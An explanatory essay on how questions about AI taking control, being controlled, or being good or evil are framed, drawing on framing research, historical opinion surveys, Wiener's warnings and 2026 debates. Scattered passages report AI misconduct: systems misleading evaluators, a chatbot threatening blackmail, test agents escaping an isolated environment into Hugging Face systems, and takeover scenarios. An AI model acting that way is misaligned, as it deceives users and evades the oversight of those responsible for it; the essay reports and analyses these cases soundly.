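# Will AI control us, can it be controlled, and is it good or evil? How the public questions are framed and what the framing does

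## The three questions and what it means to frame them

Public discussion of artificial intelligence (AI) keeps returning to three questions. Will AI take control of humanity? Can people control it? Is it good or evil? These questions are only partly about machines. Each can mean several things, and people's answers depend a good deal on how a pollster, journalist or politician poses the question. Researchers study this dependence as framing, and most of their concepts are older than the AI systems people now argue about.

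The questions have become practical. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, estimates that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI (systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task). It also describes the rise of AI agents, which act in the world with limited human oversight, for instance by writing and running software. When an agent works on its own, people have less chance to step in before a mistake does harm. By the autumn of 2026, industry leaders and heads of government were arguing in public over whether humans would stay in charge. Scams and cyberattacks that use AI are well documented, but the case for the gravest future dangers rests on laboratory studies, modelling and theory, so the way those dangers are presented has more room to sway people.

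### What a frame contains

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some of its features prominent. The most useful account here is the communication scholar Robert Entman's in *Framing* (1993). People can use a frame to define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. Entman's example was American foreign news during the Cold War. Journalists picked out certain civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and presented US support for the other side as the remedy.

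In the sentence "AI could escape human control," the problem is the loss of human control, which the speaker assumes is worth having. The cause is AI, the subject of the sentence. No other actor appears, such as the company that trained the system or the customer who gave it the password to a bank account. The moral judgement comes from the verb. Prisoners and zoo animals escape, so a listener may infer that AI belongs in confinement and that leaving it is a kind of offence. There is no explicit remedy, though "escape" suggests locks and walls more readily than legal remedies such as insurance law. The sentence still counts as a frame, because Entman allowed that a frame may lack some of the four parts.

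The sentence "Companies are selling AI systems that they cannot reliably control" could also be true of the same product. But here the cause is a business decision, people are to blame, and the remedies that come to mind are rules for sellers, such as licences or liability for damage.

Entman argued that what a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes, because an audience that never hears an alternative explanation is unlikely to think of one. "Will AI take control of us?" is about a cause, "Can people control it?" is about a remedy, and "Is it good or evil?" invites a moral judgement. None of these popular questions singles out the firms that build the systems or the governments that might regulate those firms.

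The political scientist James Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, distinguishes frames in communication (what a speaker stresses) from frames in thought (what a person considers relevant). The two can differ because readers bring their own ideas. A passing remark may stick if it fits what they already believe, and a point that a writer stresses repeatedly may make no impression. A framing effect is a measurable change in opinion caused by how someone presents an issue. Showing that readers are alarmed about AI therefore takes separate evidence, beyond alarming language in the coverage.

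A single term can also carry a frame. Entman cites the sociologist William Gamson's observation that once a term such as "affirmative action" is widely accepted, a speaker who insists on another may lose credibility or not be understood. This is one reason to pay attention to the names people use for AI, including "Super Intelligence", which the US executive branch adopted in September 2026 as its name for all AI.

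### The same facts in other words, or different facts

Researchers use the term "framing effect" for two different findings. In equivalence framing, speakers describe the same facts in different but logically equivalent words. In emphasis framing, they stress different facts, or different consequences of the same fact.

One result can illustrate both kinds of framing. Bengio and colleagues report that an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. "It found 77%" and "it missed 23%" give the same information, so anyone who thinks better of the agent after the first description than after the second is showing an equivalence effect. If one speaker says criminals could use such an agent to break into hospitals, and another says hospitals could use it to find vulnerabilities before criminals do, the two claims give different information, though both may be true.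 It remains uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more. A listener who hears only one of these claims has heard an emphasis frame.

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman reported the classic experiment on equivalence framing in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students in North American classrooms to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between two programmes. Programme A would save 200 people. Programme B offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose A.

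A separate group of 155 read the same story with different wording. Under Programme C, 400 people would die. Under Programme D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose C, although it has the same outcome as A, in which 200 of the 600 live. B and D are also the same gamble, and all four programmes save 200 people on average. Changing "saved" to "die" cut support for the certain option by 50 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

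Their explanation, which they called prospect theory, is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further unit of gain or loss counts for less than the one before. If v is the value a person puts on an outcome, v(200) is more than a third of v(600), because the first 200 lives saved count for more than the next 200. People therefore prefer the sure rescue to the gamble. For losses, the same effect makes v(−400) worse than two-thirds of v(−600), so people prefer the gamble to the certain loss. "Saved" sets the reference point at 600 deaths, so every survivor is a gain, while "die" sets it at no deaths, so every death is a loss. In the theory, people also give probabilities too much or too little weight. Its inventors described it as approximate and incomplete.

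Emphasis framing allows no such simple arithmetic, because the competing messages differ in content. Druckman cites work by Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault on government spending for the poor. People tended to favour more spending when it was presented as a chance for poor people to get ahead, and tended to oppose it when the question mentioned higher taxes. Emphasis can also change people's reasons without changing their verdict. Donald Kinder and Lynn Sanders found that white Americans opposed affirmative action under two different frames. Their views depended largely on racial attitudes when the frame was undeserved advantage, and more on how far the policy threatened their own interests when it was reverse discrimination. Likewise, two people who say they are worried about AI may be worried about quite different things.

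Scholars disagree about whether these effects reflect badly on the public. Entman imagined an issue that wins 40, 50 or 60 per cent approval depending on which of three frames people meet, and doubted that anyone could say which figure was the public's real opinion, since that would require agreement on which frame was the most accurate and fair. Druckman argues that competent citizens should not change their preferences because of arbitrary features of a description, and equivalence effects look like a failure of that kind. Emphasis effects need not be a failure, because a person who grows warier of AI after hearing about fraud, and friendlier after hearing about medical research, has been given different things to think about and may be weighing them sensibly. Druckman concluded that the evidence showed isolated cases of incompetence, and that people mostly use frames in a reasoned way.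 That seems right, but it doesn't settle who chose the considerations people heard.

### Attention and importance

Framing concerns how people see an issue once they are considering it. Agenda-setting is the process by which the public, the press or politicians come to see some issues as more important than others. The best-known version of this idea is Bernard Cohen's. He thought the press often failed to tell people what to think but was very good at telling them what to think about.

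McCombs and Shaw (1972), in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, compared the issues the media emphasised during the 1968 US presidential campaign with those voters considered important. They interviewed 100 undecided registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and asked each to name the key issues regardless of what the candidates were saying. They also sorted the political content of nine newspapers, magazines and television news programmes by topic. The emphasis the media gave each issue in their major stories correlated with the voters' judgements at +0.967, where +1 would be a perfect match.

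That figure is extraordinarily high, but McCombs and Shaw cautioned that it did not prove the effect. They had compared voters as a group with the media as a group at one moment, so editors might have been following the public. They thought this less likely, since most of the outlets were national and none of the local ones came from Chapel Hill, but the question persists. Alexander Kustov and James Dennison, in an explainer for Good Authority (2024), still call it a chicken-and-egg problem, and suggest that politicians take advantage of public attention more often than they create it. Agenda-setting research has meanwhile expanded from which issues get attention to which attributes of those issues do. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) observe in *Agenda-Setting Research* that this brings it closer to the study of framing.

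An issue's salience is how important it is to people compared with other issues. (Entman uses the word more narrowly, to mean how prominent a piece of information is to an audience.) Salience is distinct from belief, since someone can think that AI may one day do enormous damage and still not consider it when choosing a candidate, because their time and attention are limited and they have more immediate concerns, such as paying rent.

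Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, offers a way to make the difference exact. An issue is a problem for people to the degree that they are not getting what they want. It is important to the degree that it carries weight in their political judgements, where each person's weights across all issues add up to 1. How far an issue is an important problem depends on the two multiplied together:

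important problem = weight × distance between what the person wants and what the person gets

A voter might see a distance of 9 on AI, 5 on prices and 3 on health care, and give them weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Multiplying each distance by its weight gives 0.9 for AI, 2.0 for prices and 1.5 for health care. If a pollster asks for the most important problem facing the country, this voter will name prices, even though they think AI is in the worst state of the three. If prices then settle and hospitals improve until both distances shrink to 1, the products for prices and health care fall to 0.4 and 0.5. The voter will now name AI, whose product is still 0.9, although their opinion of AI has not changed.

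So the standard survey question about the "most important problem" mixes two things, and mentions of an issue may rise because other issues have improved. Asking about the most important "issue" instead hardly helps. In *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, Jennings and Wlezien (2011) found that the answers were strikingly similar and concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive". Pollsters can also ask how important each issue is to the respondent personally, but Kustov and Dennison point out that people can then call every issue very important.

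### Four terms for what could go wrong

Misuse is harm that people do with AI, rather than harm that an AI system does without being told to. Fraudsters who generate fake voices misuse AI, as do attackers who use it to write malicious code. In such cases the system may be doing exactly what its user asks.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It does not require malice or any inner life. It can arise because developers train a system towards a measurable stand-in for what they want. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. They also mention an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and ruin them. This was misaligned simply in that nobody had intended it. Developers,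 users and the wider society may want different things, so it is fair to ask whose intentions count.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems whose actions affect them. Official definitions differ in how severe the loss must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists misalignment among the possible sources. Read literally, this might include a coding agent ignoring an instruction and deleting a customer's files. Bengio and colleagues use a much stricter definition, under which the systems must be outside anyone's control and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. People who agree on the facts can therefore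 disagree about whether loss of control has already happened, because they define it differently.

The severe kind would require a system that is able to undermine control, is inclined to do so, and operates in a setting where it has the opportunity. Experts disagree about all three conditions. Some think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the danger in time, while others find even human extinction plausible. Based on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems could not yet cause such a scenario, but noted that the length of tasks agents could handle alone had been doubling about every seven months. Agents have become considerably more capable since then.

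Humans could also lose control without misalignment. A person could misuse a system by deliberately directing it to undermine human control. People could also hand over so many decisions to AI that their own control weakens, which researchers call passive loss of control. In that case nothing would have taken control from anyone, so the literal answer to the first question, "Will AI control us?", would be no.

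An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent and severe damage to humanity's future. Existential risk and loss of control can each occur without the other, though people often treat them as the same. If people regain control, the catastrophe is temporary, even if the harm is terrible. If they never regain it, humanity might still survive. The range of outcomes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) extends to the complete marginalisation of humanity, which would be existential because the damage would be permanent, although everyone might still be alive. And a group that used a perfectly obedient AI system to design a sufficiently lethal pathogen could put humanity's survival at risk without losing control of the AI.

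## Public fears of thinking machines from 1950 to 2022

People were asking whether machines would take control long before any machine could hold a conversation. The English novelist Samuel Butler suggested in his 1872 satire *Erewhon* that machines might evolve until they dominated their makers. He had also tried out a more positive idea in an 1865 newspaper letter, which treated machines as extensions of the human body that made people more capable.

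The British mathematician Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, took up Butler's idea in talks in 1951. *Mocking AI Panic*, an article about the warnings of 2014, quotes him as calling thinking machines a remote prospect but "not astronomically remote". He thought that if they came at all, they would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. He pointed out that such machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". These are reasons to expect machines to become cleverer than people, but showing that they would end up in charge also requires explaining why nobody would stop them.

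### Wiener, Samuel and the checkers program

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offered such an account in the journal *Science*. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, started from a popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. People inferred that a machine would always remain open to correction by its makers. Wiener rejected the inference. Perhaps people can eventually understand anything a machine does, but understanding takes time, and the machine may have finished long before they get there. He compared it to a car that hits a wall before the driver can react. His argument amounts to a condition for keeping control:

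time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is done

An off switch shortens only the time it takes to act, so it is useless to someone who doesn't realize it is time to use it. Wiener compared such a person to a patient whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot feel where his limbs are.

Wiener's evidence was a program that played checkers (draughts) on IBM computers. A simple game-playing program gave fixed numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained and mobility, and chose the move with the highest total. A learning program like this one also stopped from time to time to review past games and adjust the weights to fit the winning games better. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that it had escaped its maker's "completely effective control".

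Wiener also worried about the goals people would give machines. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might win on points at the cost of national survival. Since people might be unable to intervene in time, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave a machine was the one they really desired and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

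Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argued that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer set. It does nothing until someone has instructed it how to proceed. Samuel argued that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is also an illusion.

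Part of Wiener's case is vulnerable to this. He claimed that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, and argued that clever Greek slaves must have dominated their Roman masters. But a slave has interests of his own, and Wiener did not explain where a checkers program would get any.

Samuel's reply doesn't address the bottle factory example, however. The factory has no will, and it bankrupts its owner by doing exactly what he asked for. Samuel also conceded a good deal in the clause about subsidiary intentions, because his own program had followed his rules and come to play better than he could. A programmer who writes down a method for finding the steps, rather than every step, may have little idea what will come out. The British mathematician I. J. Good (1962) was already calling it a cliché that computers do only what they are programmed to do, though he allowed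 that the idea had helped to explain the computers of its day.

Speed is dangerous only when the action is also hard to undo. A checkers program can play a thousand terrible games overnight and waste only electricity. People can also test a machine slowly before they let it run fast. But Wiener argued that in his hardest case, nuclear war, any real experience sufficient to train the machine would probably have wiped out humanity already.

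Samuel did not change his mind. In comments he drafted for another mathematician two decades later, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later writing as showing "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and judged the fears largely unjustified. Wiener had been much calmer in 1952, when he thought computers were too crude compared with the brain to have any independent will. Samuel admitted that computers had since far exceeded Wiener's expectations in handling information and that the gap had narrowed greatly, but he said Wiener's 1952 conclusion was still valid. By then the conclusion depended on Samuel's own account of what programs are, since Wiener's original reason for it had weakened.

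Newspapers simplified the dispute. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, an article sceptical of such warnings, reproduces a headline about Wiener, "Machines That Think Held Evil". Another newspaper reported that IBM's experts thought electronic brains were no threat to man's place in the world. So an argument about reaction times and badly chosen goals reached many readers as a question of whether machines were wicked. When U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* asked Wiener whether computers might get the upper hand, he said there was definitely a danger, but essentially one of intellectual laziness. This danger is closer to passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions, than to a revolt.

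Computer scientists were divided as well. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes a 1972 poll of 67 British and American specialists working in or near machine intelligence. One question concerned the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered it thought the risk negligible, most of the others thought it substantial, and a few thought it overwhelming. Almost none of the specialists expected computers to reach human level within 20 years, so many of them took seriously a danger they considered decades away.

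### A tool and a thinking machine

Robert Lee ran a national survey of Americans in 1963 and published the results in 1970 as *Social Attitudes and the Computer Revolution*. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about the "electronic computer", and Lee found two independent dimensions in their answers. One was the belief that the computer was a beneficial tool for human purposes. The other was the belief that it was an autonomous thinking entity, which inspired awe and a sense of inferiority.

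Researchers find such dimensions by factor analysis, which groups together statements that people tend to answer alike. Each respondent then gets a score on each dimension. Independent here means that a person's score on one dimension does not help predict their score on the other, so the correlation between them is about zero. If attitudes toward computers simply ranged from favorable to hostile, people who scored high on usefulness would score low on awe, and the correlation would be close to −1.

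Suppose 1,000 people are asked whether computers are useful and whether they are unnerving, and half score above average on each belief. If the two beliefs are independent, someone who thinks computers are useful is as likely as anyone else to find them unnerving, so about 250 people will score above average on both and another 250 on neither. If the beliefs were perfect opposites, nobody would score above average on both.

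Noble and O'Connor, in *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage*, put 15 statements, drawn partly from Lee's survey, to users of a new computer catalogue at an Australian university library in the mid-1980s. They also found two factors, which they called distrust and positive acceptance. But they used varimax rotation, a standard method that keeps the factors uncorrelated, so the exact zero correlation between them comes from the method. Their data do show that a single scale from love to hate would have fitted badly, since distrust accounted for 17.9% of the variation in answers and acceptance for a further 13.9%.

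Some statements belonged to both factors. People who agreed that computers could make important decisions better than people tended to score somewhat higher on both distrust and acceptance, which makes sense if the same ability can be both impressive and threatening. On average, the library users agreed much more readily that computers could serve evil purposes in the wrong hands than that computers had minds of their own, so in later terms, misuse worried them more than loss of control. Whatever they thought of computers in general, 95.6% of them accepted the catalogue itself.

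Canadians had mixed views of computers in the early 1970s. *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (Social Survey Research Centre, 1972) reports a survey of 1,030 people, conducted in June 1971 for the federal Department of Communications. Large majorities thought that computers were important in scientific research (86%) and would make information easier to get (85%). Yet 62% agreed that computers made people feel they were becoming just numbers, and 28% thought computers would take over their personal lives. Only 14% believed computers could think the way humans do, so at least half of those who expected computers to take over their lives did not believe that computers thought like people.

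The researchers named the largest factor in their data "Depersonalization/Loss of Control". The people who scored highest on it tended to be outside the mainstream of employment, sure that computers would greatly affect children's lives, and anxious about leaks of personal information. This kind of loss of control has more to do with employers, bureaucracies and unwanted change than with a machine nobody can switch off. The researchers concluded that most people had two conflicting sets of attitudes, an intellectual appreciation of the benefits and an emotional fear of the consequences. The figures support the finding that attitudes were mixed better than they support the explanation that intellect and emotion were in conflict, because a person can reasonably expect computers both to help science and to take their job.

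Some pollsters of the period designed their questions accordingly. La Porte and Metlay (1973) thought it quite likely that people would expect a technology to have both benefits and drawbacks, so they asked about the two separately. In their 1972 survey of 980 Californians, reported in *They Watch and Wonder*, respondents rated how sure they were that each of 12 future technologies would have benefits, and how sure they were that it would have drawbacks. They also answered questions about technologies already in use. When asked about automated factories, 64% said automation had made life better and 19% said it had made life worse. Richer respondents were more likely than poorer ones to think technology had improved life.

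### Did the fear fade?

These surveys may not form a trend. In 1971 the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS) and *Time* magazine asked Americans whether computers dehumanise society by treating everyone as a number, and 54% agreed. Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976), conducted between February and July 1975, reported a figure of 37% among adults. Ahl, who wrote up the results, concluded that people had become more optimistic about computers in most areas.

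The two samples were different. The 843 people who responded to the magazine lived in the United States or Germany, and about a third had training or experience in computing. Such people might well be less afraid of computers, but that alone probably doesn't explain the fall. If the other two-thirds still agreed at the 1971 rate of 54%, a total of 37% would mean that only 3% of the experienced third agreed. The magazine's respondents were also not more favourable about everything, since 64% approved of using computers to store and check credit ratings, compared with 75% in 1971. Respondents who were students or aged 20 and under were gloomier than the adults about dehumanisation, and the 1971 survey had not included young people. Opinion may well have softened over those four years, but the 17-point fall is a poor measure of how much.

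Evidence from Australia seems to point the other way. P. R. Morrison repeated Lee's study with students at the University of New England in New South Wales and published the results in 1983. Noble and O'Connor report that the factor that explained most variation was a set of worries about computers destroying jobs, dehumanising people, being unreliable and having power over individual lives. In Lee's study, it had been the view of computers as a beneficial tool.

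The size of a factor measures how much people differ, not how afraid they are, so this result doesn't show that fear had overtaken hope. If every student had been equally terrified, fear would have explained none of the variation. Morrison's students evidently disagreed more about the dangers than about the benefits. They were also students in another country, 20 years after Lee's national sample of Americans, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of time from those of place and age.

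By the end of the 1970s, the most concrete worry about computers was the privacy of records. In January 1980, The Christian Science Monitor's *US weighs computers* reported on a national survey by the pollster Louis Harris. In the survey, 60% of Americans thought computers had improved the quality of life, but slightly more than half saw a threat to privacy, and 80% said computers made it easier to obtain confidential information improperly. As personal computers spread, Friedrich's *The Computer Moves In*, in *Time*, suggested that the computer revolution might be complete when people saw the machine as a useful combination of calculator, television and typewriter instead of a "fearsome challenger to their intelligence".

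The older fear persisted. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, tracked *New York Times* coverage from January 1986 to June 2016 and found that the ideas of losing control of AI and of using AI for healthcare had both become more common than in the past. Fast and Horvitz used the coverage as a stand-in for public opinion, which is convenient when no poll goes back that far, but the two can diverge.

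By the end of the period, surveys that asked about AI by name had become large and international. Kelley, Moessner and colleagues (2020), in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, questioned 10,005 people in eight countries on six continents. The four words in the title are the main themes they identified in people's feelings, and the mix varied from country to country. Lee's two dimensions are still recognisable in these themes, but nobody repeated his questions on comparable national samples across these decades, so the surveys cannot show whether the public as a whole became more or less afraid between 1963 and 2022.

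### Stories about machines that rebel

Wiener illustrated his argument with the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom nearly drowns him because he cannot stop it fetching water. Burck's (1964) *Fortune* magazine article, *Will the computer outwit man?*, opened with the same apprentice, along with Frankenstein's monster and the androids of science fiction. Authors and readers could already draw on such stories when thinking about machines, and the stories differ on what goes wrong.

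The word "robot" comes from the Czech writer Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (*Rossum's Universal Robots*), in which a race of artificial humans turns against its creators. Theatres around the world staged it as quickly as translators could work, according to Nemenyi (2023). The robots are manufactured workers, and the Czech word behind their name means forced labour, so the play is as much about masters and servants as about machines.

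The American writer Isaac Asimov was tired of such plots and named the fear behind them the "Frankenstein complex". His own robots have built-in safety rules, though in many of his stories the rules have unexpected results. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), HAL, the computer that runs a spaceship, kills crew members after learning that they may disconnect it. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network decides almost instantly to exterminate humanity. Both machines are closer to Wiener's argument than Čapek's rebels are, because HAL resists correction and the network acts too fast for anyone to intervene. But film-makers need a villain, so both also seem to have the will that Samuel said no machine could have.

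In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study how people imagine AI, identified four hopes, each with a matching fear, across some 300 works of fiction and non-fiction. People hope to live much longer, and fear losing their humanity in the process. They hope for freedom from work, and fear becoming obsolete. They hope that machines will satisfy their desires, and fear that humans will stop needing one another. They hope for power over others, and fear that the machines providing it will rise up against them.

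In Cave and Dihal's account, whether people get the hope or the fear in each pair depends on whether they control the machine. The same machine brings ease to those who direct it and obsolescence to those who don't. This may help explain why Lee's two beliefs are so compatible, since a machine has to be very capable to fulfil either the hope or the fear. The account doesn't show that fiction caused the public's anxieties, because storytellers draw on worries that people already have. The Canadians who felt like numbers in 1971, for example, probably got that feeling from their bills.

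### The warnings of 2014

In 2014 several famous people brought the old fear back into the news. The physicists Stephen Hawking, Frank Wilczek and Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in The Huffington Post that creating AI "would be the biggest event in human history" and might also be the last, a statement quoted in *Mocking AI Panic*. That December, Hawking told the BBC that AI could supersede humans. Turing had also used the word "supersede" on the radio in 1951.

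Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014 that with AI "we are summoning the demon". He compared AI's developers to the man in stories who is sure he can control the demon with a pentagram and holy water. The image recalls Samuel's genie but adds a moral judgement. Musk suggested that there should perhaps be some national and international regulatory oversight.

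Several AI researchers objected. In a November essay titled *Artificial Intelligence Is a Tool, Not a Threat*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI anytime in the next few hundred years. He thought people who were alarmed had confused real but narrow progress in machine learning with the far larger task of building something that had a will. In December, Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, argued that people were equating intelligence with autonomy, and that a computer could become very good at solving problems without ever setting its own goals. But AI researchers were divided. Russell, who had signed the warning with Hawking, was the co-author of a standard textbook on AI.

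Brooks's title treats as alternatives two things that Lee's respondents had been able to believe together and that Wiener had thought were both true. His point about will is essentially Samuel's and has the same weakness, because a system can do great damage in pursuit of a goal that somebody gave it. The essay forecast that abilities would grow slowly, but within 12 years AI systems were writing large programs and proving famous conjectures. Etzioni's distinction is still sound, but it is less reassuring than it was in 2014. Companies have since deliberately given AI agents considerable autonomy, because customers want software that can work unsupervised.

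## What people mean when they ask whether AI can be controlled

A company that lets software work unsupervised has given up some control on purpose, like a manager who stops reading every letter before it goes out. Whether that is a problem depends partly on whose control is at stake. In "Can people control AI?", "people" may mean a job applicant, a regulator, the engineer who runs the system or humanity as a whole, and the answer can be yes for one of them and no for the others.

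### Five kinds of control

The most ordinary kind of control is a person's say over AI in their own life. People would need to know when somebody is using AI to judge them, be able to refuse without serious consequences, and be able to have a human review the result. Many people seem to lack this control. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 US adults, in which 31% of employed people said their job required them to use AI. About three-quarters of respondents wanted employers, companies and schools to disclose when they use AI to evaluate people, and fewer than 6% disagreed. In research that the Pew Research Center published in 2025, more than half of US adults and more than half of AI experts wanted more control over the use of AI in their own lives.

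Workers and consumers ask whether AI can be controlled, and so do people who are used to being in charge. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) reports that 86% of business owners and executives wanted their business to prioritize full ownership and control of the AI systems, data and models they use. Some Formula 1 drivers have also complained that AI now influences how their engines deploy power.

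The question can also be whether governments can control AI companies, which would require officials to be able to inspect a system, keep it off the market if it is dangerous, and make the company obey. Stuart Russell, the textbook author who signed the 2014 warning with Hawking, argues for such control in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*. He thinks that only slowing development down is like driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wants companies to be allowed to proceed only if they demonstrate that their systems are safe, as makers of aeroplanes and medicines must. Russell says that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI broadly agree, but that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta does not and that President Trump considers the whole story of AI risk a hoax.

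Several AI companies, including Meta and Anthropic, signed an accord in September 2026 that provides for internal and external reviews of their technology, as NDTV's *Meta AI Chief Alexandr Wang Warns Of 'Superintelligence'* (2026) notes. The accord is voluntary, so it is better evidence of what companies are willing to do than of what a government can make them do. The American public would apparently go further, since 59% of respondents in the Rutgers survey wanted strict regulation of AI, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation.

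When AI safety researchers ask whether AI can be controlled, they usually mean by its operator. An operator controls a system if they can notice that it is going wrong, correct it, and stop it if correction fails, within the time limit that Wiener described in 1960. This is easy with an everyday chatbot, since the user can close the window, but harder with agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment reached the internet and got into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the actions against Hugging Face. OpenAI afterwards changed how it tests and protects agents. It had temporarily lost control of its system in the broad sense used in the EU's code of practice, but not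 under the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

The damage a disobedient system can do depends on what its operator has connected it to. The same report lists three factors to consider: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. An agent that ignores an instruction can do little harm if it only drafts emails, but much more if it also sends payments.

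Asking whether AI can be controlled can mean asking whether humans will keep the last word on important decisions such as parole, medical treatment or war. Keeping it takes more than a human signature. The person signing has to understand the case well enough to refuse, and people have to remain able to take the decision back. Russell presses this question, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has made it a diplomatic cause.

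Fewer than one in ten of the Rutgers respondents would let an unsupervised AI system decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or whose medical procedure comes first. More would accept AI as an assistant (34% for hiring and 26% for parole), but between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, would keep AI out altogether. The respondents came from an online panel and were not a random sample, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, but the margin is wide enough that even fairly large errors would not change the overall result.

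People may want control over AI but not exercise it at work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct the errors when doing so took extra effort. An institution can therefore put a human formally in charge while most decisions still follow the machine's suggestions.

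This leaves open who holds the power that AI gives. A system that obeys its owner perfectly is under the owner's complete control, but everyone else may then have more to fear from the owner. For them, AI can be controlled only if they can check the people in charge through courts, elections or competition. The Foundation for American Innovation's piece describes focus groups in which young Americans worried that AI was shifting power from people like them towards companies and employers.

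Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults about several of these worries, using the term "superhuman AI". It was published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. 66% thought the risk that AI might become impossible to control was a good reason not to develop it. 65% said the same about power being concentrated in whoever created it, and 65% about AI replacing human decision-making. All six risks in the survey scored between 61% and 66%. Respondents may care about each of them equally, or they may have been giving one general verdict on the technology six times. When respondents were asked who should decide whether and how to develop such systems, international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations came ahead of technology companies. Only the 15% of respondents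 who knew least about what AI can already do put the companies first.

### One agent, several answers

Suppose a large landlord uses an AI agent to choose tenants. The agent reads applications, checks records and sends out offers and refusals. As far as the landlord is concerned, AI can be controlled, because staff can stop the agent with one click, which has worked every time, and it follows new instructions when they give them.

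An applicant the agent rejects sees none of this. Nobody tells her that a machine made the choice, she has no right of appeal, and the other landlords in town rent the same agent, so she has no control. Her government has some if an official can demand the agent's records and order the landlord to change its rules, but very little if the official can only ask. A manager formally approves each refusal, but he handles 300 a day, spends about 90 seconds on each, and has overruled the agent twice this year, so human control over the decision is weak. The power to decide who lives in the town has passed from dozens of letting clerks to one landlord and its software supplier.

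The agent in this example isn't disobeying anyone, so making it more obedient would not help the applicant, and could hurt her if the landlord wants something unfair. A right of appeal would help her, but not an engineer whose system resists correction. So an executive who says that AI is under control and a campaigner who says that it isn't may both be describing this agent accurately.

### Will AI control humanity?

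The popular question about takeover is whether AI will control people, which reverses the question of whether people can control AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, treats the two as a single choice. Digi24's *„Nașul AI” îi va avertiza pe liderii UE* reports his view that people will not control a superintelligent AI, meaning one that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field, and that it will control them. The second claim needs a further step, because people can be unable to control something, such as the weather, without being controlled by it. For AI to control people, it would have to direct what happens to them, either in pursuit of some goal or because people had let it.

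Paul Christiano uses "takeover" to mean the deliberate version. He helped invent the technique of training chatbots on human feedback, and he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces lectures in which he describes AI systems that pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today. He says that anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks many people would probably die, but his definition also covers a takeover that ended human self-government without killing anyone.

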